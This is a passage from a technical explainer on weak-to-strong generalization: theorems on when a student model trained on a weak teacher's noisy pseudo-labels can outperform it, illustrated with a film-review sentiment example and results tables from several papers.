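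P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

If c is 0.8, for example, any half of B must have neighbors that make up more than 40% of A. This requirement does not apply to very small parts of B, and q is the size cutoff.

To explain pseudolabel correction, let B be the reviews of one class that the teacher labeled correctly and A the reviews of that class that it mislabeled. High expansion then means that the mislabeled reviews are mixed in among the correctly labeled ones. The random teacher's errors have this property because almost any review has some paraphrases that get the right label and some that get the wrong one. The sarcasm-blind teacher's errors may lack it. If every paraphrase of a sarcastic review is also sarcastic, A and B share no neighbors and c is 0, but c can be much higher if the neighborhoods include paraphrases without sarcasm.

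### Why a robust student can't copy every mistake

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a negative review calls watching the film "an incredible burden". The keyword rule labels it positive because it contains "incredible", but correctly labels a paraphrase with "a horrible burden" as negative. A student that treats the two reviews as equivalent gives them the same label, so it can't match the rule's labels on both. It either corrects the rule's mistake by labeling both negative or gets the paraphrase wrong too by labeling both positive.

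With more neighbors, the correct answer gives the lower training loss. Suppose a negative review has ten paraphrases and the teacher labels eight of them correctly. A robust student that answers "negative" to all ten disagrees with the teacher twice, while one that answers "positive" disagrees eight times. Training rewards agreement with the teacher, so it favors "negative". This doesn't require identifying the two wrong labels, because a robust student can't fit them without disagreeing with the other eight.

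A little algebra turns this into a limit on the student's error. Take the reviews of one true class that the teacher labeled, in a task with two classes, and let

- α be the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half
- b be the share of right labels that the student spoils
- k be the share of wrong labels that it corrects

The student disagrees with the teacher whenever it spoils or corrects a label, so its rate of disagreement is

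d = (1 − α)b + αk

It is wrong whenever it spoils a right label or fails to correct a wrong one, so its error rate is

s = (1 − α)b + α(1 − k)

Subtracting one from the other gives

s = d + α − 2αk

If the student corrects nothing, its error is the teacher's error plus every disagreement. Expansion guarantees that it corrects something. The student is right on a share 1 − b of the correctly labeled reviews, and the neighbors of those reviews make up at least c(1 − b) of the mislabeled ones. A robust student gives neighbors the same answer, so it gets these right as well, and k is at least c(1 − b). If the student spoils no more than a quarter of the right labels, k is at least 3c/4, and therefore

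s ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2)

### The pseudolabel-correction theorem

Real students aren't robust everywhere. Lang and colleagues' theorem adds a term for this, where ρ is the share of these reviews at which the student is not robust:

s ≤ [2α / (1 − 2α)] · ρ + d + α(1 − 3c/2)

It has two conditions besides α being below one half:

- The sets must satisfy (c, q)-expansion with q below ¾(1 − 2α). Only those sets U have to expand that a student of the given kind can produce, meaning sets of correctly labeled reviews at which some such student is both right and robust.
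- The share of reviews at which the student disagrees with the teacher or isn't robust can be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4. This ensures that it keeps at least three quarters of the right labels.

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20% of a class, c is 0.8, and a perfectly robust student disagrees with the teacher on 20% of the reviews. The bound is 0.20 + 0.20 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.16, so the student is certain to beat the teacher. If the student isn't robust at 5% of the reviews, the bound rises to 0.19. At 10% it is 0.23, which no longer guarantees that the student beats the teacher, although it may still do so in practice.

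A student has to disagree with its teacher to outperform it, even though disagreement raises the bound. If inputs with right and wrong labels are neighbors, a robust student must disagree with the teacher somewhere. When d is as low as robustness allows, most of the disagreements fall on wrong labels. Disagreements beyond that are mostly new errors.

This also partly explains the puzzle about perfect imitation. Training a student harder to match its teacher helps as long as the student stays robust, but hurts once the student starts fitting the labels by giving different answers to near-identical reviews.

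The theorem also holds for students that are robust only on average, but it then needs a stricter kind of expansion. If a student changes its answer for 2% of random paraphrases overall, then at most 10% of reviews can have more than a fifth of their paraphrases labeled differently from the original. Under the stricter condition, neighborhoods must stay large even after a small fraction of the links between reviews is removed, so that a few links can't account for all the expansion.

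### Reviews that the teacher skipped

The second theorem covers reviews on which the teacher abstained, and it also relies on the student's consistency across neighboring reviews. If a robust student makes a mistake on an unlabeled review, it makes the same mistake on that review's labeled neighbors. Where those neighbors are labeled correctly, the student's predictions disagree with the training labels. A student that fits its training labels well therefore can't make many mistakes on the unlabeled reviews.

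Let m be a perfectly robust student's error rate on the unlabeled reviews of one class. Suppose these reviews expand at a rate c both to the correctly labeled reviews and to the mislabeled ones. Its mistakes spread to at least a share cm of the correctly labeled reviews, and its correct answers spread to at least a share c(1 − m) of the mislabeled ones. Both cause disagreement with the teacher, so

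d ≥ (1 − α)cm + αc(1 − m)

and solving for m gives

m ≤ (d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

The full theorem replaces this with q if q is larger, and adds (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) times the share of unlabeled reviews on which the student isn't robust. It also requires d plus that share to be below c(1 − q − α). Co-training with independent views is the special case in which c = 1, q = 0 and the student is always robust.

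Lang and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require correct answers to spread to the mislabeled reviews, but its bound is much weaker, d/(c(1 − α)) for a perfectly robust student. With a teacher error of 0.2, c of 0.8 and disagreement of 0.2, it guarantees that the student is wrong on at most 31% of the unlabeled reviews, compared with at most 8% when the requirement is included.

### The test on film reviews

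Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb, a balanced set of film reviews with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The teacher counted the words "incredible" and "horrible", labeled each review by whichever appeared more often, and abstained on ties. It labeled only 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT. They trained it five times, each time on a random 80% of the labeled reviews, and used the remaining 20% to decide when to stop training, with the teacher's labels instead of clean ones.

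The table shows the results on the reviews that the rule labeled. The student's figures are the worst of the five runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error (α) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule (d) | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

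The theory's bound distinguishes the class where the student improved on the rule from the class where it did not. The bound is below the rule's error for negative reviews, where the student corrected most of the rule's mistakes, and above it for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than the rule.

The published bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem. The simple version gives almost the same result for positive reviews:

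0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.497) ≈ 0.37

For negative reviews it gives 0.09 instead of 0.05, which is still below the rule's 0.11. The simple version barely applies to the positive reviews, because its second condition requires a disagreement of at most 0.29, and the student's is exactly 0.29.

The next table shows average accuracy over the five runs, in percent. It includes results for the reviews on which the rule abstained and for a bag-of-words student trained on the same labels.

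| | Negative, labeled | Positive, labeled | Negative, unlabeled | Positive, unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 89.5 | 67.1 | – | – |
| Bag-of-words student | 89.5 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| SentenceBERT student | 95.5 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 74.9 |

On positive reviews with a label, the SentenceBERT student was on average two points better than the rule. But its accuracy varied by several points between runs (a standard deviation of 4.6), so neither the average gain nor the worst-case loss means much. The two tables are also slightly inconsistent for negative reviews, where the average error of 4.5% is higher than the supposed worst case of 4%, but the correction is large by either figure.

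The bag-of-words student copied the rule exactly and called all other reviews negative. The same kind of student reached 84.9% accuracy with clean labels, so it was able to learn sentiment, but it wasn't robust. Replacing "incredible" with "horrible" reversed its answer, so nothing kept it from fitting every mistake in the labels.

The SentenceBERT student was 81.8% accurate over the whole test set, compared with 89.4% for the same student trained on clean labels. Most of the benefit came from coverage expansion (classifying reviews without pseudo-labels), because 94% of the reviews had none. On those reviews, the theorem bounded the student's error at 0.37 for negative reviews and 0.33 for positive ones, while the student's worst errors were 0.16 and 0.29, respectively. The bounds are loose, but both are below the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

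### How far to trust the measured expansion

Expansion must hold for every set of reviews that a student might get right, and checking them all is computationally infeasible. As a shortcut, Lang and colleagues took each review that the rule had mislabeled and generated a neighbor that the rule would label correctly. A language model first paraphrased the review without either keyword, and GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence to include the keyword that would lead the rule to the correct label. A classifier trained on clean labels filtered out paraphrases that seemed to have changed the review's sentiment.

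They then took each of the five trained students and divided two numbers:

c ≈ (share of mislabeled reviews whose generated neighbor the student gets right) / (share of correctly labeled reviews that the student gets right)

The measured expansion was the lowest of the five results. Using one neighbor per review underestimates c because it misses connections through the review's other paraphrases, but looking at only five students can overestimate c by missing the set that expands worst.

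Lang and colleagues also prove that expansion measured on a sample is unlikely to be much higher than the true value if the sample is large relative to the student's complexity. That theorem is of little use here because the rule mislabeled only about 300 of 25,000 reviews, and the student had 768 adjustable weights.

A more serious gap is that the published bounds omit the term for reviews at which the student isn't robust. This probably doesn't matter for correction on negative reviews. If the other figures are right, the tighter bound would stay below the rule's error until the student was non-robust at about a quarter of those reviews. But for coverage expansion on negative reviews, the measured expansion from unlabeled to correctly labeled reviews was only 0.16, so the theorem's condition fails if the student is non-robust at more than about 2% of the unlabeled reviews.

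The test also covers just one task, with a linear student on fixed features. A fully fine-tuned language model can change its features to fit the labels, and may become less robust as it does so. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are limited in scope and that their method for finding the worst set is a heuristic. The evidence for the theory's central prediction comes from only two classes of one dataset, and correction was expected in just one of them.

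The website owner also cannot use the bound in place of a test, because the bound depends on α and c, and calculating either one requires knowing which pseudo-labels are wrong.

### Earlier bounds

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) had already used expansion to explain why self-training works. Its version of expansion requires the neighbors of any set of the teacher's mistakes to take up at least c times as much of the class as the set itself, where c is above 3. The student minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the teacher and the share of examples for which its answer changes within the neighborhood. If the classes never share neighborhoods, the student's error is at most 2/(c − 1) times the teacher's, which is half the teacher's error when c = 5.

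Their theorem suits methods that train for consistency, as Xie and colleagues did with distorted photographs, but it fits keyword rules less well. Lang and colleagues adapted it by counting every abstention as a mistake, but the adapted version applies only if the teacher labels at least two thirds of the examples, and the IMDb rule labeled 6%. The weights in the training objective also depend on the expansion c, so whoever trains the student has to know c in advance.

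The two theories also work in opposite directions. Wei and colleagues start from mislabeled examples that the student gets wrong and ask whether these mistakes spread to correctly labeled neighbors, while Lang and colleagues start from examples that the student gets right and ask whether the correct answers spread to mislabeled neighbors. In the IMDb test, Wei and colleagues' theory required an expansion above 0.49 for positive reviews, but the measured value was 0.32. Lang and colleagues' theorem holds for any c above zero, but its bound is too weak to show correction when c is low.

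The bound that Fu and colleagues proved for label models is too loose to show correction, because it adds the student's disagreement with the merged labels to the total gap between the label model's probabilities and the truth. For a rule with error rate α in both classes, that gap is 2α for each correctly labeled review and 2(1 − α) for each mislabeled one, which averages to the 4α(1 − α) in the formula for the keyword rules. The bound doesn't depend on how the reviews relate to each other or on whether the student is robust, so it can't be used to distinguish the SentenceBERT student from the bag-of-words one.

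### Later tests and extensions

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, applied the correction theorem to a very different task, outlining cell nuclei in images of rat brains. Their teacher was the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose image model, after automatic cleanup of its output. They did include the term for non-robustness:

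| | Value |
|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 0.19 |
| Measured expansion | 0.43 |
| Share of examples where the student isn't robust | 0.15 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 0.17 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.32 |
| Student's actual error | 0.16 |

The bound is twice the student's actual error and well above the teacher's, so it didn't predict the correction that Bai and colleagues observed, though they consider it reasonably close to the result. Even with a perfectly robust student, the bound would have been about 0.24. The result is compatible with the theorem, but almost any other result would have been too. The student also had advantages that the theory doesn't cover, including extra image channels and artificial examples of overlapping nuclei.

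Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, ask what kind of data produces useful expansion. They distinguish easy patterns, which the teacher can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. In the film example, the word "horrible" is an easy pattern and a disappointed tone is a hard one. When a review has both, the teacher can label it reliably from the word, and the student can learn from it to recognize the tone and then classify disappointed reviews that contain no keyword. Shin and colleagues call the share of examples with both patterns the overlap density, and adapt Lang and colleagues' theorem to it.

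They tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model teaching an 8-billion-parameter one, and on nine datasets from the WRENCH benchmark, with Snorkel as the teacher. In each case they varied the share of overlapping examples in the training data, and students generally improved as it rose. Students trained with few overlapping examples could do worse than their teachers, while those trained with many came close to students trained on clean labels.

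The patterns aren't directly visible in real text, so Shin and colleagues had to guess which examples overlapped. They assumed that examples on which the teacher had low confidence contained only hard patterns, and set those aside. From the rest, they picked the examples whose internal representations were most similar to those set aside. Replacing low-confidence examples with overlapping ones probably also made the labels more accurate, so some of the improvement may come from cleaner labels and not from overlap.

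In a simulation where the patterns were controlled directly, most of the gain came on examples with only the hard pattern, as the theory predicts. When overlap was low, the student was worse than its teacher on the easy examples, because it had learned errors from the noisy labels on the hard ones.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses Lang and colleagues' theory to explain that filtering labels by confidence helps by lowering the teacher's error rate α. But it warns that a strict filter makes the remaining examples less like the discarded ones. In terms of expansion, the discarded examples may then have too few labeled neighbors for the student's correct answers to reach them.

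*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyzes teachers that have learned a misleading shortcut, a feature that correlates with the class in some data but not in general. The theory separates both models' errors into those from noisy labels and those from the shortcut. The student learns less of the shortcut from its teacher if the two models represent it differently. A teacher that misses sarcasm would therefore do less harm to a student that represents positive-sounding wording differently.

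## Which teacher errors the student can learn

A linear student learns the part of its teacher's error that its features can express and filters out the rest. The exact formula applies to numerical labels, such as ratings, and measures error as the squared difference from the true value.

### Two reviews that look the same to the student

Suppose the website owner wants to predict ratings out of 10, and the student represents two reviews, A and B, with identical features. The student must give both the same rating, and training with squared error leads it to the average of their labels. If the true ratings are 4 and 7, a student trained on clean labels predicts 5.5 for both, with an average squared error of 2.25.

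Two teachers rate A three points too high. The inconsistent teacher rates B one point too low, and the generous teacher rates B one point too high. Both teachers have an average squared error of (9 + 1)/2 = 5.

| | Inconsistent teacher | Generous teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for A and B | 7 and 6 | 7 and 8 |
| Teacher's error | 5 | 5 |
| Student's rating for both reviews | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Student's error | 3.25 | 6.25 |

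Each pair of ratings can be plotted as a point, with A's rating on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The student can reach only the diagonal line where the two ratings are equal, and training takes it to the point on that line nearest to the labels. It therefore learns the part of the teacher's error that runs along the line, but not the part at right angles to it. The generous teacher overrates both reviews, so its errors run mostly along the line, while the inconsistent teacher's errors run mostly across it.

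### The projection identity

Li and Cai prove the general version. Think of a function as a list of predictions, one for every possible review. Assume that the student is a linear model on fixed features and has unlimited unlabeled text. Let f be the true values and e the teacher's errors, so that the labels are f + e. Each of these splits into a part the student can represent (∥) and a part at right angles to everything it can represent (⊥):

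f = f∥ + f⊥  and  e = e∥ + e⊥

Fitting the labels by least squares keeps the parts the student can represent and drops the others, which is what mathematicians call a projection. The student therefore predicts f∥ + e∥, and subtracting the truth leaves an error of e∥ − f⊥. These two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add:

student's error = ‖f⊥‖² + ‖e∥‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the average square over all reviews. The teacher's error is ‖e∥‖² + ‖e⊥‖², so

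gain = teacher's error − student's error = ‖e⊥‖² − ‖f⊥‖²

The student's gain over its teacher is the teacher error it filters out minus the part of the target it misses. In the example, the student misses 2.25 of the target. It filters out 4 of the inconsistent teacher's error, for a gain of 1.75, but only 1 of the generous teacher's, for a loss of 1.25. The same arithmetic applies in Li and Cai's earlier example, where the student misses 2 of the target and inherits either 1 or 4 of the teacher's error, for a total error of 3 or 6.

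Better features can therefore help or hurt. A student that could tell A and B apart could represent the target exactly, but it would also copy both teachers exactly. The ideal student has features that can represent the target but not the teacher's mistakes.

Pretraining the student differently from the teacher can help, partly because a teacher's errors often reflect its own features, and a student with other features may be unable to represent them. If a teacher's error is spread evenly over 100 independent directions and the student can represent 30 of them, the student learns 30% of the error.

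### Disagreement as an estimate of the gain

If the student can represent the target completely, f⊥ is zero and the gain equals the filtered error. This is also the amount by which the trained student still disagrees with its labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this disagreement the misfit and prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

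The teacher can be any function, but the theorem makes three assumptions about the student:

- It can represent the target using its pretrained features.
- It finds the best possible fit to the teacher's labels over the whole distribution of inputs.
- The functions it can choose from form a convex set, which means that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. A trainable linear layer on frozen features meets this condition.

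The proof uses the triangle formed by the teacher, the student and the truth. The student is the point in the convex set nearest to the teacher. The truth is also in the set, so by convexity the whole line segment from the student to the truth is in it. No point on that segment can be nearer to the teacher than the student is, so the triangle's angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. The square of the side opposite that angle (from the teacher to the truth) is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which is the inequality above.

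The misfit only compares the student with the teacher, so the owner could calculate it without any clean labels. It would be a good estimate of the gain only if the student can represent the target. The student can't in the example with two reviews, where the misfit is 0.25 with both teachers even though the student improves on one and does worse than the other. If the true ratings had both been 5.5, the misfits would have been 4 and 1, equal to the gains.

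A second theorem covers a student that can only get within a squared error of ε of the target. It loosens the guarantee by an amount proportional to √ε, so an ε of 0.01 adds on the order of 0.1. It also adds a term for limited data, and halving that term takes 16 times as many pseudo-labeled examples. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

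Lang and colleagues' bound, by contrast, gets worse as the student disagrees more with its teacher. The two results are compatible because Charikar and colleagues' guarantee applies to a student that already agrees with its teacher as closely as it can, not to one that disagrees because it was poorly trained.

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. The extension still requires either a convex set or a student that averages k models. Averaging adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

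Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that typical neural classifiers don't form a convex set. Their version drops the convexity assumption and the assumption that the student can represent the target. But it holds only on average over many random training runs of teacher and student, and it has an extra term that can cancel the gain. This term vanishes when the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have produced that student. In this result, the student therefore gains by removing errors that vary between versions of the teacher. If the teacher is a single prompted model that always gives the same answers, that average is the teacher itself, and a student that matches it gains nothing.

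### Why a less accurate teacher can be the better choice

The label models described earlier estimate each teacher's accuracy and give more weight to the better ones. Li and Cai show that this weighting can be the wrong way to train a student, even though it makes sense when the goal is accurate labels.

Suppose two teachers make unrelated errors. Teacher 1 has an error of 10, and the student inherits 0.1 of it. Teacher 2 has an error of 1, and the student inherits 0.9 of it. The table compares two ways of averaging their labels.

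| | Weights for the most accurate labels | Weights for the best student |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of teacher 1 | 9% | 90% |
| Weight of teacher 2 | 91% | 10% |
| Error of the averaged labels | 0.91 | 8.11 |
| Error the student inherits | 0.74 | 0.09 |

The weights in the right-hand column make the labels about nine times worse, but the student inherits only an eighth as much error. Weighting by accuracy gives teacher 1 almost no weight, even though the student would have filtered out its errors anyway. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between the two inherited errors can be arbitrarily large.

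Adding a teacher can likewise reduce label error without improving the student. Suppose one teacher overrates review A by two points and another overrates review B by two points, with no other errors. Averaging their labels halves the mean squared label error, from 2 to 1, but the student's shared rating for A and B is still one point too high, as it was with either teacher alone. A third teacher that overrates A by two points and underrates B by two has an error of 4, twice that of either of the others, but its mistakes cancel in the student's shared rating.

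We don't know how often real teachers behave like this. Li and Cai tested only synthetic data. The rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the teachers' errors had no preferred direction, but 0.34 when the errors were structured. Finding the best weights also requires some clean labels, because the inherited error depends on the true labels.

### Regularization and early stopping as filters

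A projection either keeps an error completely or removes it. Other training methods keep a fraction of each error, and the fraction depends on λ, which measures how strongly the inputs vary in the error's direction in feature space.

Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, keeps a fraction λ/(λ + κ) of the labels' component along a direction with eigenvalue λ, where κ is the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops after time t keeps a fraction 1 − e^(−λt). The table shows these fractions for three directions.

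| Strength λ | Ridge, κ = 0.2 | Stopped at t = 3 | Stopped at t = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 3% | 26% |

Both methods help when the target lies mainly in strong directions and the teacher's errors lie in weak ones. If the errors are in strong directions, the student learns them early. For example, positive-sounding wording is probably a strong direction for most language models, so stopping early may not prevent a student from learning to call sarcastic reviews positive.

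These filters also shrink correct labels, so the student trained on clean labels is a less reliable upper bound on performance. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the true value is 1 and the student predicts half of any label it trains on. It predicts 0.5 when trained on the correct label, but 1 when trained on the teacher's incorrect label of 2. The performance gap recovered (PGR) can therefore exceed 1 for a regularized student.

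Several papers study this in random-feature models, where a fixed random layer transforms the input and training adjusts only the final linear layer. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a student trained with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, can have a better scaling law than its teacher, meaning that its error falls faster as the data and models grow. This isn't true of linear regression without a penalty.

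*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyzes early stopping. The teacher's random features add errors to its labels, and the student learns these errors more slowly than it learns the target. After the student has learned the target but before it has learned the errors, it outperforms its teacher. For a target with a single component, stopping at the right moment can make the student's error roughly proportional to the square of the teacher's, so a teacher error of 0.01 might become a student error of about 0.0001.

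For more complicated targets, the gain may be smaller because each component has its own best stopping time. If the teacher can learn every component, the student can still improve substantially over a range of stopping times. If the teacher can't learn some component, no stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor. The student can remove errors that come from the teacher's random features, but it can't recover a component that is absent from the labels.

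### Too few examples to copy the teacher

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a setting without any of these advantages. The teacher and student are linear models with the same features, trained without a penalty or early stopping. Each has the smallest weights that fit its training labels exactly. The student can still outperform the teacher if it has few enough pseudo-labeled examples.

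Suppose both models have 400 weights. With 400 or more examples, the student can recover the teacher's weights exactly. With fewer, it recovers them only partly. If it has 100 examples, for instance, it keeps some fraction of the teacher's weights along each of 400 directions. These fractions add up to 100 on average, and they are larger in the stronger directions. A shortage of data therefore acts as another soft filter. This filter doesn't help if all directions are equally strong, because it then shrinks the target and the errors by the same proportion.

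In simulations with 400 weights and a teacher trained on 200 noisy examples, the useful number of pseudo-labels depended on the noise and on how quickly the strength of the directions fell off:

| Fall-off in strength | Noise in the teacher's training labels | Student outperforms its teacher with |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | Lower | More than about 17 examples |
| Faster | Lower | More than about 38 examples |
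| Faster | Higher | 1 or 2 examples, or more than about 29 |

In all three cases the gain disappears at 400 examples.

Zeinalpour and Najafi also study a random-feature model in which the student can have more features than the teacher. In this model, the effect of adding pseudo-labels can reverse twice. In one setting, with 400 input dimensions, 16 teacher features and 320 student features, their formulas predict that the student outperforms its teacher with about 45 to 143 examples, does worse with about 143 to 649, and outperforms it again with more. Within the middle range, the student does worst near 320 examples, where the number of examples matches the number of student features and the fitted weights become unstable. Beyond 649, the filtering comes from the limited number of features, and extra examples only make the fit more stable.

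### Fitting every wrong label without harm

A student can sometimes fit every pseudo-label exactly, including the wrong ones, and still classify new examples almost perfectly. Wu and Sahai (2025) prove this for an idealized classification task in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. "Benign overfitting" means fitting the errors in the training labels without losing accuracy on new data.

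In one analysis, the teacher trains on a few clean labels and then labels a much larger collection of examples for the student. Both are linear models with far more features than examples, fitted with the smallest weights that match their labels. The student has all of the teacher's features, so it could imitate the teacher perfectly. It has an advantage because the feature that determines the true class stands out more among its features than among the teacher's.

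As the problem grows, the teacher's accuracy falls toward 50%. The student's accuracy approaches 100% if it has enough pseudo-labels, and stays near 50% if it doesn't. To fit the wrong labels, the student spreads small weights over a huge number of weak features, whose effects mostly cancel on new examples, while the faint signal about the true class adds up across the labels. In some cases, the same student would do no better than chance if it trained only on the teacher's few clean labels.

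This result doesn't contradict the projection identity, which assumes unlimited unlabeled text. But it requires very convenient data, in which the features follow a normal distribution and one of the student's most prominent features alone determines the class. If a feature for positive-sounding wording were equally prominent, the theorem would not rule out the student learning the teacher's mistakes about sarcasm.

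### When more training undoes the gain

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns its own features. The teacher is a linear network, and the student is a small convolutional network with one nonlinear layer. Each example contains noise along with easy patterns, hard patterns or both. As in Shin and colleagues' theory, the teacher can use only the easy patterns, and the student learns the hard ones from examples that contain both.

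In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 40% of examples had only easy patterns, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The teacher was wrong on about half of the hard-only examples, which made it 85% accurate overall. Among examples with a hard pattern, its correct labels outnumbered its wrong ones by about three to one.

Oh and colleagues found that when data is scarce, the student fits its training labels perfectly, mainly by memorizing the noise in each example. With very few examples, it learns too little about the hard patterns and is about as inaccurate as its teacher. Above a certain number, it learns those patterns well and outperforms the teacher, even though it fits every wrong label. In the simulation, the student's accuracy was close to its teacher's with 75 examples and higher with 2,000.

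When data is plentiful, the student learns the patterns before it memorizes the noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at an early point in training, the student predicts the true label of every training example, including the mislabeled ones, and is almost always right on new examples. In their experiments, test accuracy was nearly perfect at this stage with 20,000 examples. As training continued, the student fit its labels more closely and its test accuracy fell, often to about the teacher's level or slightly below.

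Oh and colleagues offer an explanation for this decline, though they haven't proved that it must happen. Once the student fits the correct labels well, those labels have little further effect on its weights. The wrong labels, most of which belong to examples with only hard patterns, still produce large losses, so further training pushes the student to unlearn those patterns.

They also tested classifying pairs of handwritten digits as both even or both odd. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard and added noise around the edges. The teacher was a small network trained on 500 clean labels, and the student was a larger convolutional network trained for 300 passes through its data. The table shows average test accuracy in percent over five runs.

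| Pseudo-labeled examples | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| 1,000 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| 1,500 | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| 2,000 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| 2,500 | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory suggests. But the students' accuracy had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4.0 points across runs, so the fall could be due to chance.

### What carries over to fine-tuned language models

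None of these theorems covers full fine-tuning of a language model, where all the weights can change. The projection identity comes closest to applying when the owner freezes the model and trains only a linear layer on top. Full fine-tuning changes the features, and so changes which errors the student can represent. Wu and Sahai point out that if the weights stay close to their starting values, fine-tuning behaves much like training a linear model on fixed features. This condition is more plausible for a short training run than for a long one.

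A large language model can also represent almost any labeling of its training texts. It can fit nearly all of the target and nearly all of the teacher's error, so the projection identity by itself predicts that it will imitate its teacher. If such a student outperforms its teacher, the more likely reasons are early stopping, limited data, or wrong labels being harder to learn than right ones.

Lower squared error also doesn't necessarily mean more correct labels. Suppose a teacher outputs 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time, which gives a squared error of 0.20. A student that outputs 0.2 where the teacher outputs 0, and 0.8 where the teacher outputs 1, has a squared error of 0.16 but classifies every review the same way. Suslov and Hashimoto's student models may have improved partly in this way. The results of Wu and Sahai and of Oh and colleagues don't have this problem, because they concern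 classification accuracy directly.

Experiments with language models support some of the general predictions. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite *Distillation Scaling Laws*, in which Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that training on too many teacher-labeled examples made students overfit to their teachers, even when the students were much more capable than the teachers. Burns and colleagues found that stopping training early helped on some tasks.

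In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the gap between the student's error and the teacher's is at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A student trained to agree almost completely with its teacher can therefore barely outperform it. They also trained the older language models GPT-2 and Pythia to predict which of two replies people had judged less harmful. The same student did better when its teacher was larger. This fits their advice to choose a good teacher, but the experiment didn't test whether the student filtered out particular errors.

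### Whether the student has to be larger

The theories differ because they assume different causes for the teacher's errors. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model, the errors come from noisy and limited training data, and a student of the same size can remove some of them. In their random-feature model, the errors come from the teacher having too few features, and the student can outperform the teacher only if it has more features and trains on a suitable number of pseudo-labels.

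*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that, in linear regression, a student can outperform its teacher because it is more limited, for example because it trained for fewer steps. The limit filters out noise that the teacher learned in weak directions. Xu and colleagues, however, find that being larger can help the student. In a ridge regression example, the leftover term in their inequality goes to zero as the student grows, while the misfit stays above zero, so a large enough student outperforms its teacher on average.

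Charikar and colleagues argue that the student's success depends on the quality of its features, which doesn't always increase with model size. When they had little data for learning the features, a less expressive model learned better ones and made a better student. A larger pretrained model often has features that express the target better, but its size also lets it express more of the teacher's errors.

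The theories also seem to conflict on whether a student can learn something its teacher can't represent, because they assume different data. In Oh and colleagues' analysis, hard patterns that the teacher can't detect often appear alongside easy ones, so the teacher's correct labels contain information about the hard patterns, and the student learns them. The early-stopping analysis uses a random-feature model in which the components of the target are unrelated to each other. If the teacher can't represent one of them, its labels contain no information about that component, so the student can't recover it.

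## How a teacher's mistakes pass to the student

A fine-tuned language model can learn almost any labeling, so theory alone doesn't settle whether it will learn its teacher's mistakes. In experiments it learns some of them, and copying isn't the only way a mistake can pass from one model to the other. Take a teacher that labels sarcastic film reviews positive. The student could end up with the same fault in four ways:

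- It learns from the labels that sarcastic praise counts as positive.
- It starts out leaning only slightly toward "positive", and the owner then retrains it on its own output, which turns the leaning into certainty. Researchers call this confirmation bias.
- It already misread sarcasm before training, because its pretraining resembled the teacher's. The wrong labels then give it no reason to change.
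- Sarcasm was rare in the data the teacher learned from but is common in the reviews it labels, so a minor weakness now spoils many labels.

### Weak language models as teachers

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large study of weak language models as teachers. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. For each task, they split the data in half, trained a small model on the correct labels for one half, and used it to label the other half. They then trained a larger model on those labels.

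They tried three kinds of task:

- 22 language datasets on subjects such as sentiment, ethics and common sense, all converted to two roughly balanced classes. The students trained on soft labels.
- Chess puzzles, in which the model had to give the best next move. The student trained on the teacher's chosen moves for 50,000 puzzles.
- Reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. OpenAI used this data to train ChatGPT.

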